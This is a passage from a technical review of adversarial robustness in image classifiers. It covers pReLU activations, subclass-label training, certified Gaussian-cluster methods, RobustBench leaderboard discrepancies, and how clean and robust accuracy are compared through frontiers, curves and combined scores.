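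Min and Vidal write that these results "fully prove" their conjecture for $p > 2$, but this is an overstatement. The conjecture concerned logistic or exponential loss and random initial weights. Their analysis of the alignment phase also applies to those losses, but their analysis of the growth phase does not. Random weights also violate the last assumption. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any centre is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so almost every neuron starts close to a border. Which centre it then turns towards depends on the particular training examples, and the theorem does not cover this early stage.

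The guarantees also require impractical values. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the initial weights must be of the order of $\alpha^{8K}$, which is $10^{-80}$ for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 10$. To guarantee a radius of 0.6 with $p=3$, the network's output must be within about 0.00002 of $F_p$.

One step in the robustness proof mistakenly treats the network's output as proportional to the length of the input. The output grows as the $p$-th power of that length, but redoing the calculation with the correct power still gives the stated radius.

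### Simulations on artificial data

The simulations suggest that training finds the predicted classifiers under much milder conditions. In 2024, Min and Vidal trained networks with 2,000 hidden neurons on data with $d = 1{,}000$, ten subclasses and six positive centres. They used random initial weights with a standard deviation of $10^{-7}$ and repeated the training ten times at each of several noise levels.

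With $p = 1$, the trained networks were close to $F_{\text{avg}}$, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the neurons that contributed most to the output pointed along the two class averages. With $p = 3$, the networks were close to $F_p$, and the main neurons covered all ten centres. The pReLU network was much more robust under an ℓ2 PGD attack. When Min and Vidal increased the number of subclasses to 20, the ReLU network became more fragile and the pReLU network stayed robust, as expected from the radii in the table. They estimated the distance to each ideal classifier by searching for the input with the largest difference, but they could have missed an input with a larger difference.

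Min and Vidal (2025) compared random initial weights with weights nudged towards randomly chosen centres to satisfy the theorem's last assumption. Both networks converged to $F_3$, but the neurons with random initial weights took longer to align. This supports the claim that the assumption is needed for the proof rather than for the result, at least for the one data distribution they tested, which had five subclasses in each class.

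They also compared pReLU with other changes to the network, on data with 12 positive and 8 negative subclasses and $d = 2{,}000$. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, a four-layer ReLU network, a network with the smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier all failed to become robust. A pReLU network with $p = 3$ came close to the best possible robustness. It lost this advantage when its initial weights had a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.0001, so pReLU makes the network robust on these data only if training starts from small weights.

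Normalisation matters as much as the power. A network that cubes the ReLU without dividing by $\|w\|^2$ can represent the same functions as a pReLU network with $p=3$, since the output weights can absorb the division. Yet in the simulations it did not become robust, even when training started from small weights.

The size of the weights may explain this. Earlier theoretical work found that, among the networks that fit the data, gradient descent often reaches one with small weights. Suppose a network must output 1 at each of six positive centres. It can use one neuron pointing along their average, or six neurons, each pointing at a different centre. The next table gives the smallest sum of squared weights for each solution, relative to the sum needed to fit a single centre with one neuron.

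| Activation | One neuron on the average | Six neurons on separate centres |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU ($p=1$) | 2.4 | 6 |
| pReLU, $p=2$ | 6 | 6 |
| pReLU, $p=3$ | 14.7 | 6 |
| Cubed ReLU without normalisation | 3.8 | 6 |

The cosine between the average and each centre is only $1/\sqrt6 \approx 0.41$. At $p = 3$, the averaging neuron's output at a centre therefore shrinks to 0.07 times its maximum, and it needs a total strength of 14.7 to make up for this. Without normalisation, a moderately longer weight vector is enough, because the output grows with the cube of its length. Averaging then again requires smaller weights overall. This comparison ignores the path that training takes, so it makes the simulation result plausible but does not prove it.

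### Why the power cannot grow without limit

The radius of $F_p$ at the centres is already at its maximum when $p = 2$. Raising $p$ further strengthens the preference for single centres but slows training. As $p$ grows, a neuron's output and gradient approach zero for every input that does not point exactly along its weights, so those weights barely change.

The slowdown is severe in high dimensions, where random neurons start nearly at right angles to every centre. While the cosine $c$ with the winning centre is small, it grows at a rate of about $p\,c^{\,p-1}$. Starting from $c_0$, the neuron therefore needs a time of about

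$$\frac{1}{p(p-2)\,c_0^{\,p-2}}$$

to align. For $d = 1{,}000$, a typical $c_0$ is about 0.03. Alignment then takes about 12 times as long with $p = 4$ as with $p = 3$, and about 4,000 times as long with $p = 6$.

The theoretical guarantee also weakens as $p$ grows, because the term that reduces the guaranteed radius is of order $\alpha^{2/p}$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 0.22 at $p = 3$ and 0.46 at $p = 6$, and it approaches 1 as $p$ increases further. The theory does not determine which $p$ is best for a given dataset, and the upper limit in the 2024 conjecture has no stated value.

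### Training on subclass labels

Li and colleagues found a way to make a ReLU network robust on these data without changing the activation. Their method labels each training example with its subclass and trains the network to distinguish all $K$ subclasses. To classify a new example, it adds the predicted probabilities of the subclasses in each class and chooses the class with the larger total.

They proved that gradient descent then turns each neuron towards a single centre. Clean accuracy is again almost 100%, and the classifier is robust up to a constant radius, which does not shrink as $K$ grows. The network needs no power or bias because it turns its scores into probabilities with exponentials, which suppress small wrong responses. The theorem has the same strict requirements on dimension and sample size as their result on feature averaging.

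The robust result depends on gradient descent as well as on the labels. Li and colleagues constructed a network in which the neuron for each subclass points along its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network identifies every subclass almost perfectly and has a very low loss, yet a perturbation proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ defeats it. Gradient descent does not arrive at this solution.

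In a simulation with ten subclasses, neurons trained on two labels responded about equally to all the centres in their class, while those trained on ten labels each responded mainly to one centre. The network trained on ten labels was also more robust under ℓ2 PGD attacks, and the same was true of ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This method requires someone to know and label the subclasses. A pReLU network needs only the class labels, but the theory behind it assumes that the subclasses form well-separated clusters.

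## What the pReLU experiments show

The theory of pReLU networks applies to well-separated clusters of artificial data. In 2024, Min and Vidal also trained pReLU networks on real images, using a collection of photographs and MNIST with two sets of labels. All the networks had standard training, so any robustness beyond that of a ReLU network has to come from the activation.

### Odd and even digits

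In one experiment, a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons classified MNIST digits as odd or even, so each class had five natural subclasses, one for each digit. Min and Vidal subtracted the average training image from every image and normalised the result. The normalisation keeps training stable, because the output of a pReLU neuron depends strongly on the length of its input. After the centring, two images of the same digit usually have a strong positive correlation, while images of different digits have a small or negative one. This loosely resembles the theory, where the centres are at right angles to each other.

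The networks were trained for 50 passes through the data with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and the training was repeated ten times. The test images were then attacked in pixel space with APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD that AutoAttack uses, at several ℓ∞ budgets. Robust accuracy rose with $p$, and the pReLU networks were also slightly more accurate than the ReLU network on clean images.

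The theory does not explain this result. It predicts that each neuron will turn towards one subclass, but Min and Vidal report that the neurons did not learn individual digits. The theory also requires tiny initial weights, whereas these networks started from Kaiming initialisation, a common rule that sets the variance of the weights according to the number of inputs (about 0.0026 for 784 pixels in its usual form).

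Min and Vidal suggest another explanation, based on the pattern of activity in the hidden layer. They put the hidden outputs into a matrix $A$, with one row for each training image, and computed its stable rank,

$$\frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\|A\|^2} = \frac{\text{sum of the squared singular values of } A}{\text{largest squared singular value of } A}.$$

The stable rank is 1 if every image produces the same pattern of activity up to a scale factor, and it rises as the activity spreads over more independent patterns. It was much higher for pReLU networks than for the ReLU network. The researchers conjecture that pReLU networks are more robust because they learn more distinct patterns within each class.

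But the power can raise the stable rank even if the network learns nothing new. Suppose two neurons respond to one image with 0.8 and 0.6, and to another with 0.6 and 0.8. The stable rank of these responses is 1.02. Cubing all four numbers raises it to 1.17, although the neurons' weights have not changed. Applying the same activation to the weights of both networks before computing the stable rank would make the comparison fairer.

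### All ten digits

Min and Vidal also trained networks with the same design to recognise the ten digits separately. The next table gives averages over five runs, which differed by less than a percentage point.

| | $p=1$ (ReLU) | $p=2$ | $p=3$ | $p=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
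| Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ1 budget 5 | 50.0% | 74.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ1 budget 10 | 9.8% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 40.2% |

Robust accuracy rises with $p$ in every row. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the boundary error falls from 94.1 points for the ReLU network to 34.3 points for $p = 4$.

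The gains are surprising because this task was not designed to have subclasses. Each digit might still contain natural groups, such as sevens with and without a crossbar, but Min and Vidal did not look for any. Setting $p = 2$ already gives about half of the total gain at the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and most of the gain at 0.05. According to the theory, a power of 2 suppresses weak responses but does not turn neurons towards single centres. Suppressing weak responses may therefore matter more on MNIST than changing what the neurons learn.

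Clean accuracy hardly changes. It rises by 0.1 points from $p = 1$ to $p = 3$, then falls by 0.2 points at $p = 4$, or about 20 more mistakes on 10,000 test images. For a single pair of networks, a fall of this size would be clear evidence of a real loss only if there were fewer than about 100 images that one network got right and the other got wrong. Each network makes 180 to 200 mistakes, so there could easily be more than 100 such images.

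### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

The ReLU network in the table had standard training, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Published results for adversarially trained MNIST networks are much stronger:

| Network | Training | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, ReLU | Standard | 0.1 | 4.0% |
| One hidden layer, pReLU with $p=4$ | Standard | 0.1 | 63.7% |
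| Network of Zhang and colleagues | TRADES, β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 91.09% |
| Network of Zhang and colleagues | TRADES, β = 5 | 0.1 | 95.65% |
| Convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues | Adversarial | 0.3 | 89.3% |

Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. The MNIST network that Croce and Hein attacked has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, so it has at least that accuracy at 0.1. This is almost 30 points above the pReLU network's 63.7% at 0.1 with $p = 4$, which comes from an attack and may overstate that network's robust accuracy. Min and Vidal give no results for the digit networks at 0.3, but the robust accuracy of the $p = 4$ network cannot exceed 63.7% there.

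The small change in clean accuracy does not distinguish pReLU from adversarial training either. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy on MNIST, and its clean accuracy of 98.8% is higher than that of any pReLU network in the table. MNIST is so easy that even a method that reduces clean accuracy substantially on harder datasets may reduce it only slightly on MNIST.

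These comparisons mix different architectures. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the image and usually classify images better than networks with one fully connected hidden layer. Training the 500-neuron ReLU network adversarially and comparing it with the pReLU network would help isolate the effect of architecture. The pReLU network does take much less computation to train.

### Could small gradients have weakened the attacks?

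A power above one flattens a neuron's response to inputs that barely activate it. If the input and weight vector both have length 1 and the angle between them is $\varphi$, the slope is $p\cos^{p-1}\varphi$. At 80°, this is 1 for a ReLU, 0.35 for $p = 2$, 0.09 for $p = 3$ and 0.02 for $p = 4$. Small gradients alone do not stop APGD, because it keeps only their signs or rescales them. But the gradient can point in an unhelpful direction if the neurons that an attacker should activate have almost no slope.

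The artificial problem with one neuron for each centre shows how this can happen. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.75, an attacker who starts from a positive centre can lower the correct response from 1 to 0.47 and raise one wrong response from 0 to 0.53, which changes the label for every $p$. A gradient attack may never find this perturbation. Suppose it has lowered the correct response by $u$ and raised the wrong one by $t$. Once the perturbation has used up the budget, further steps raise $t$ only if

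$$t^{\,p-2} > \frac{(1-u)^{p-1}}{u}.$$

In 1,000 dimensions, a random start typically gives a $t$ of about 0.02, and the attack soon pushes $u$ close to 0.75. For $p = 2$, the condition becomes 1 > 0.33, so $t$ grows and the attack can succeed. The condition requires $t$ to exceed 0.08 for $p = 3$ and 0.14 for $p = 4$. The starting value is below both thresholds, so $t$ shrinks towards zero. The attack then stalls with a correct response of about 0.25 and wrong responses near zero, which makes the example look robust even though it is not.

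This calculation uses an idealised classifier. The neurons in the MNIST networks did not learn individual digits, so several may respond to the same image and give the attack a better direction. Robust accuracy also falls as the budget grows in every norm, as it should. The calculation shows only that an overestimate is possible, and more likely for $p = 3$ and $p = 4$ than for $p = 2$.

Min and Vidal conclude that the gain does not depend on the choice of attack, but the attacks they report do not establish this. They varied the norm but did not compare different ways of searching for a perturbation. They name APGD as their ℓ∞ attack but do not specify its loss, number of steps or number of restarts, and Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss alone can be decisive. They name no algorithm for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 results.

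The pReLU results do not cover the full AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, a method that does not use gradients. Other useful checks would be to start the search from an image of another class, reuse perturbations found on the ReLU network, or replace pReLU's slope with a ReLU's during the search. The gain at $p = 2$ is the most likely to remain under these tests, because pReLU's slope shrinks least at that value.

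### Photographs and pretrained features

The third experiment used Caltech256, a collection of photographs of objects in 256 classes. Min and Vidal passed the photographs through a ResNet152, a deep convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and took the values from the layer just before its final classifier. These values, called features, form clusters that match the original classes. Min and Vidal grouped the 256 classes into ten larger ones regardless of meaning, so each new class contained about 26 unrelated clusters. They then trained a pReLU network with 2,000 hidden neurons on the features, without changing the ResNet152. Both clean accuracy and robustness increased with $p$.

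Min and Vidal specify that the MNIST attack altered pixels, but they do not state whether the Caltech256 attack altered the photographs or the features. If it altered the features, the experiment tested only the small network on top. A ResNet152 with standard training can turn a tiny change in a photograph into a large change in its features, so robustness to small feature changes would guarantee little robustness to changes in the photograph. For example, if the features can move by up to 100 units for each unit of change in the pixels, a safe distance of 0.5 in the features guarantees a safe distance of only 0.005 in the photograph.

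If the attack altered the photographs, the result is much more impressive, because the pReLU network was robust to perturbations that had already passed through a fragile feature extractor. Until the type of attack is known, the experiment supports only the claim that pReLU can help on clustered features.

In May 2026, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, a group that includes Vidal, used clustered features in a way that takes account of the encoder, the network that produces them. They started from FARE-4, a version of the image encoder CLIP that had already undergone adversarial training, and trained it further so that its features formed Gaussian clusters. Their method works as follows:

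1. It fits one Gaussian to the features of each class, recording its centre, its shape and the share of examples in that class.
2. It assigns a new image to the class whose Gaussian gives the features the highest score. The score accounts for the distance from the centre, the shape of the cluster and the size of the class.
3. It uses the lead of the winning score to calculate how far the features could move without changing the label.
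4. It converts this distance into an ℓ2 radius for the image by using the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which measures how strongly a small change in the image can move the features.

If two classes are equally common and have round clusters of the same size, the distance in step 3 for an image at the centre of either cluster is half the distance between the centres. For centres $\sqrt2$ apart, this is $\sqrt2/2$, which is also the limit for pReLU networks on orthonormal clusters. This method uses no pReLU and fits one cluster to each class, so it does not test the idea that a network should learn subclasses.

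On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues compare it with earlier methods based on randomised smoothing:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters in pretrained features | 90.14% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 86.2% | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| Best ensemble of smoothed networks at radius 1.0 | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

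These figures are not strict certificates, because the Lipschitz constant is an estimate. CLEVER estimates it by sampling gradients near the image and extrapolating to the largest. If the true constant is larger than the estimate, the real safe radius is smaller than the reported one. The theoretical guarantee also weakens when the features are not exactly Gaussian. If the KL divergence between the true and fitted distributions is $\kappa$, certified accuracy may be lower by up to $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, which is 10 percentage points for $\kappa = 0.02$.

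The adversarially trained encoder may also account for much of the robustness. On ImageNet, the method reached a certified accuracy of 45.7% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 54.3% and 67.0% for two methods that first remove noise with a diffusion model. The method took 2.7 minutes per image, while the diffusion methods took about 26 and 36 minutes.

### Other changes to the activation

Raising a ReLU to a power predates pReLU. In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) trained networks on MNIST using rectified polynomial units, $\max(0,z)^n$, with $n$ = 2, 3, 20 or 30. The output for each class depends on the difference between two of these polynomial values. When the two values are close, their difference is roughly proportional to $\max(0,z)^{n-1}$, so $n = 2$ behaves much like a ReLU. Unlike pReLU, the formula does not divide by the length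 of the weights.

The clean error was 1.51% for $n = 2$, 1.44% for $n = 3$, 1.61% for $n = 20$ and 1.80% for $n = 30$. Clean accuracy was slightly lower at the highest power, as in the pReLU experiments. Units with small $n$ responded to features that several digits share, such as a stroke, while most units with large $n$ responded to something close to a complete digit.

Krotov and Hopfield then altered each of the 10,000 test images until it just crossed the decision boundary between a network's top two predicted classes. The images altered against the $n = 2$ and $n = 3$ networks looked like the originals with a little speckled noise, and the $n = 30$ network still classified 97% of them correctly. When they attacked the $n = 30$ network itself, the images on its decision boundary looked like a mixture of two digits, which suggests that the attack had to make larger changes.

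These results measure transfer, the use of images made against one network to attack another, not robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Each network misclassified almost all the images made against it, because the procedure continued until the label changed. An attacker who knows that the target has $n = 30$ would attack that network directly, so the 97% does not show how the network would perform under AutoAttack.

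The benefit of smooth activations in adversarial training is better established. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in the input can abruptly change the gradient that the attack and the training use. Smooth adversarial training replaces the ReLU with a function whose slope changes gradually. On ImageNet, this raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points. On CIFAR-10 with six million additional generated images, a smooth activation with an adjustable shape raised robust accuracy by 2.69 points, to 61.96%, on a wide ResNet and by 4.54 points on a ResNet-18. Both results used an adversarially trained ReLU network as the baseline, a comparison missing from the pReLU experiments.

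For $p$ above one, pReLU also has a slope that changes gradually, so it might help adversarial training in the same way. But its slope is zero for every negative input and close to zero for small positive ones, whereas many smooth activations still have a substantial slope at zero. Neurons with almost no slope learn slowly and provide little gradient for the attacks used in training. Success on MNIST also may not carry over to harder images. Capping a ReLU's output at a low maximum, a related change, makes MNIST networks more robust but fails on medium and large datasets because gradients vanish.

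No one appears to have published an independent replication of the pReLU image results. Min and Vidal did not combine pReLU with adversarial training in these experiments, and they used it only in networks with one hidden layer, including the one on top of the ResNet152. pReLU is harder to use in a deep network because the powers multiply from layer to layer. In a network with three pReLU layers at $p = 3$ and no biases, the output grows with the 27th power of the input's length, so doubling the input multiplies the output by about 134 million. A deep version would probably need to normalise the signal between layers, which would also change the gradients.

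## Pairs, curves and single scores

For each power $p$, Min and Vidal reported one clean accuracy and six robust accuracies, at two budgets in each of three norms. Most papers report only a classifier's clean accuracy and its accuracy under one attack at one budget. Some draw a curve instead, and some combine the accuracies into a single score. These summaries can rank the same classifiers differently, so whether a method appears to improve the trade-off may depend on which summary the researchers use.

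### The pair and the leaderboard

RobustBench lists each network's clean accuracy beside its robust accuracy at a fixed budget, and ranks the networks by robust accuracy. Its standard test is AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks. Croce and colleagues accept a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are not zero in general, which rules out defences that round the pixel values.
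- It gives the same output every time it sees the same image.
- It does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or expensive.

Defences that break these conditions often stop standard attacks without being robust, and no standard test evaluates them reliably. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may bias the leaderboard and intend to relax them if such a test appears.

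Researchers who submit a network must have a public paper and share the trained weights, at least privately, so that the organisers can repeat the test. The leaderboard can temporarily include a network without its weights, but marks the result as unverified. It also marks networks that used additional training data, which helps both clean and robust accuracy.

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a separate column lists the lowest value anyone has found. The two columns usually agree closely. In 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 network had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest known attack. A network by Xiao and colleagues was an exception. Its original paper reported 52.4%, AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reached 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of once. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients,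 lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

The choice between these columns may determine which network leads. Bunzel, who used the AutoAttack figures, lists a network by Amini and colleagues as the most robust in all four of the tracks he surveyed. Their method, MeanSparse, modifies a network after training. RobustBench also has a Model Zoo, a collection of networks that anyone can download. As of May 2026, the Model Zoo gives all four MeanSparse networks a lower robust accuracy, and none of them leads:

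| Track | MeanSparse, Bunzel's figure | MeanSparse, Model Zoo | Leader in the Model Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% |

Croce and colleagues do not explain the difference. For the leading networks of 2021, the Model Zoo lists the lowest known accuracy instead of the AutoAttack figure, so the lower MeanSparse figures probably also come from a stronger attack. If so, the largest network by Bartoldson and colleagues is the most robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, rather than the MeanSparse network.

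The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks grew from 63 entries in the original paper to 98 in Bunzel's count, and the ImageNet one from 6 to 30. Additions have since slowed or stopped. The newest network Bunzel found dates from 2024. At the end of August 2025, RobustBench's code had last been changed on 31 March, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. More recent methods, such as RAAT, therefore lack this independent test.

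Ranking by robust accuracy can favor a network with a small gain in robust accuracy despite a much larger loss of clean accuracy. In the Model Zoo, a network by Gowal and colleagues with 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy ranks directly above another of theirs with 91.10% and 65.87%. Out of 10,000 test images, the higher-ranked network correctly labels 23 more under attack but 236 fewer without one.

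Clean and robust accuracy together don't show how a network performs on individual classes or on other kinds of image corruption. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies widely between classes, and that ℓ∞ attacks reduce accuracy unusually sharply on pictures of deer. They also tested several CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. A network with standard training labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while an adversarially trained network by Rice and colleagues labelled 22.0% correctly. Fog is an extreme case, since adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

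### Dominance and frontiers

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on at least one. A network with 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy dominates one with 88% and 57%. If the second network instead had 92% and 55%, neither would dominate the other. The frontier consists of the networks that no other network dominates.

To find it, sort the networks by robust accuracy, start from the highest, and keep each network whose clean accuracy exceeds that of every network above it. The Model Zoo has 76 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one of which had standard training. Only three remain:

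| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| *MixedNUTS* | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Earlier mixture with a trained mixing network | 95.23% | 68.06% |

Both mixtures dominate even the network with standard training, which has 94.78% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. The mixtures contain much larger standard networks pretrained on additional data, so this result does not show that a network can become robust without losing clean accuracy. A frontier drawn from a whole leaderboard combines differences in method, data and network size, so judging a training method requires a frontier of networks that share an architecture and a training set.

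A network can also reach the frontier by a trivial margin. The earlier mixture is on it because it labels four more of the 10,000 clean images correctly than *MixedNUTS* does. Without the two mixtures, the frontier would include a network by Kang and colleagues with 93.73% clean and 64.20% robust accuracy. That network labels five more clean images correctly than the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, but 951 fewer under attack.

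Errors in the robust accuracies can move networks on or off the frontier. With the AutoAttack figures, all four MeanSparse networks are on the frontier, because each has the highest robust accuracy in its track. With the Model Zoo's lower figures, a network of the same basic architecture dominates each of them.

On a plot of clean accuracy against robust accuracy, the frontier should be drawn as a staircase, because a straight line between two networks would suggest that someone could build a classifier with any combination of accuracies along it. That is possible if the system chooses one of the two networks at random for each image and the attacker cannot predict the choice. Its expected clean accuracy is then a weighted average of the two clean accuracies, and its expected robust accuracy is at least the corresponding average. But RobustBench excludes random classifiers, and for deterministic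 ones the line would include combinations of accuracies that no one has measured.

### Two kinds of curve

One kind of curve plots a single network's accuracy against the attacker's budget, ε. It starts at the clean accuracy and never rises, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Its height at ε is the share of images that the network labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. A steep drop between two budgets means that many images have their nearest adversarial example at a distance between those two values.

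The other kind of curve, a method's trade-off curve, plots clean accuracy against robust accuracy at a fixed test budget while one training setting varies, such as the β of TRADES or the training budget. Each point is a separately trained network.

The results of Hou and Liu for plain adversarial training contain both kinds. They trained five wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, each at one ℓ∞ budget, and tested them all with AutoAttack at several budgets:

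| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.37% | 25.18% | 2.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 94.67% | 85.66% | 73.62% | 44.23% | 7.42% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 85.56% | 77.53% | 57.17% | 19.96% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 84.95% | 79.14% | 63.09% | 31.49% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 80.94% | 75.03% | 60.88% | 37.51% |

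Each row shows how one network's accuracy changes with the test budget. Pairing the clean column with any robust column gives a trade-off curve. At a test budget of 8/255, all five networks are on the frontier. At 4/255 or 2/255, the network trained at 4/255 dominates the one trained at 8/255. At 1/255, the network trained at 1/255 dominates all three trained at larger budgets. The last column alone does not show that training at 8/255 is a poor choice against weaker attackers.

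When two curves of accuracy against budget cross, the better network depends on the budget. Hou and Liu trained several versions of TCN, their network that receives the budget as a second input, and varied how often training used clean images. These are the results for two versions based on a wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10:

| Share of training draws with budget 0 | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
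|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.19% | 88.98% | 82.62% | 69.40% | 48.27% |
| 33% | 94.56% | 88.49% | 82.32% | 68.87% | 46.63% |

The version trained on more clean images is 0.37 points more accurate without an attack and 0.30 to 1.64 points less accurate at every other budget in the table. If accuracy changed linearly between the first two budgets, the curves would cross at about 0.4/255. Which version looks better in a paper that reports a single score therefore depends on whether that score is clean accuracy or robust accuracy at 8/255.

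Two features of the test limit what these curves show. First, TCN received the true budget each time, so each curve joins five different settings of the network, but the rule that accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows applies to one fixed classifier. Second, the attack was 20-step PGD. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the version with 33% clean draws by a further 22 points at 8/255. Hou and Liu give no AutoAttack figures for the other version, so the two could rank differently at 8/255 under the stronger attack.

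Changing a setting can raise both clean and robust accuracy on one architecture and trade them off on another, so researchers have to measure the curve for each. With TCN on a ResNet-18, raising the share of clean draws from 20% to 43% increased clean accuracy from 92.08% to 93.85% and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 43.45% to 45.16%. But on the wide ResNet, raising the share from 20% to 50% increased clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.91% and reduced robust accuracy from 48.27% to 43.71%.

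A trade-off curve is most useful for comparing methods. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with β, TRADES had 87.01% clean and 44.68% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 85.22% and 48.22% at β = 2. Suppose a new method reaches 86.1% and 46.5% with the same network and attack. It is more robust than TRADES at β = 1 and more accurate on clean images than TRADES at β = 2, so neither setting beats it on both measures. But it lies on the line between them, so TRADES with an intermediate β would probably do just as well. A new method improves the trade-off only if its points lie beyond the old curve, and locating that curve requires testing the old method at more than one setting.

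The points on a curve also have to come from the same training procedure. Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 using TRADES with a weight of 0.2, and reported 91.49% clean accuracy and 3.31% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues reported 89.56% and 37.71% with the same weight (β = 0.2) and nominally the same architecture, budget and number of attack steps. Something other than the weight must account for most of this difference, so drawing one curve through both sets of results would be misleading.

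### Combining the accuracies into one score

A single score puts every classifier in order, which a pair of accuracies cannot do. The order depends on how the score weighs the two. Let $A_c$ be clean accuracy, $A_r$ robust accuracy and ρ the expected share of inputs that an attacker alters. Three possible scores are

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{A_c + A_r}{2}, \qquad \text{harmonic mean} = \frac{2A_c A_r}{A_c + A_r}, \qquad \text{weighted accuracy} = (1-\rho)A_c + \rho A_r .$$

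These scores disagree about a classifier with 94% clean and 48% robust accuracy and another with 85% and 55%:

| Score | 94% clean, 48% robust | 85% clean, 55% robust |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | **71.0** | 70.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 63.5 | **66.8** |
| Weighted accuracy, 10% of inputs attacked | **89.4** | 82.0 |
| Weighted accuracy, 70% of inputs attacked | 61.8 | **64.0** |

The first classifier is 9 points better on clean images and 7 points worse under attack. The weighted accuracies are therefore equal when $9(1-\rho) = 7\rho$, which gives ρ = 9/16, or about 56%. The arithmetic mean is the weighted accuracy for ρ = 50%, which is below that point, so it ranks the first classifier higher, by 1 point.

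The harmonic mean is lower than the arithmetic mean whenever the two accuracies differ:

$$\text{harmonic mean} = \text{arithmetic mean} - \frac{(A_c - A_r)^2}{2(A_c + A_r)} .$$

The difference $A_c - A_r$ is the boundary error, so the harmonic mean is below the arithmetic mean by a penalty that grows with the square of the boundary error. The penalty is 7.5 points for the first classifier, whose boundary error is 46 points, and 3.2 points for the second, whose boundary error is 30. A network with no robust accuracy gets a harmonic mean of zero, however accurate it is on clean images.

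The relative weight that the harmonic mean gives to the two accuracies also varies between classifiers. A small gain in robust accuracy raises the mean $(A_c/A_r)^2$ times as much as the same gain in clean accuracy. One point of robust accuracy is therefore worth about 3.8 points of clean accuracy for the classifier with 94% clean and 48% robust accuracy, and about 2.4 points for the one with 85% and 55%. It is hard to think of a practical use in which the relative importance of the two kinds of error would vary in this way.

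Weighted accuracy has a clearer meaning, which is the expected share of correct answers if an attacker alters a randomly chosen share ρ of the inputs and always finds a damaging perturbation when one exists. Among the three networks on the CIFAR-10 frontier, the earlier mixture scores highest when ρ is below about 2.4%, *MixedNUTS* between 2.4% and 27%, and the network of Bartoldson and colleagues above 27%.

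But some networks on a frontier do not have the highest weighted accuracy at any value of ρ. The network by Kang and colleagues is one example, although no single network dominates it. Without the mixtures, it beats the network by Bartoldson and colleagues only if ρ is below about 0.5%, and beats the standard network only if ρ is above about 1.6%, so it cannot beat both at the same ρ.

The right value of ρ, the share of attacked inputs, is also hard to know. An attacker may appear rarely but choose the images on which the network is fragile, and a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. Replacing the share of attacked inputs with an estimate of the relative harm would account for this difference, but the estimate could only be made for a specific application.

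### Averages over several budgets

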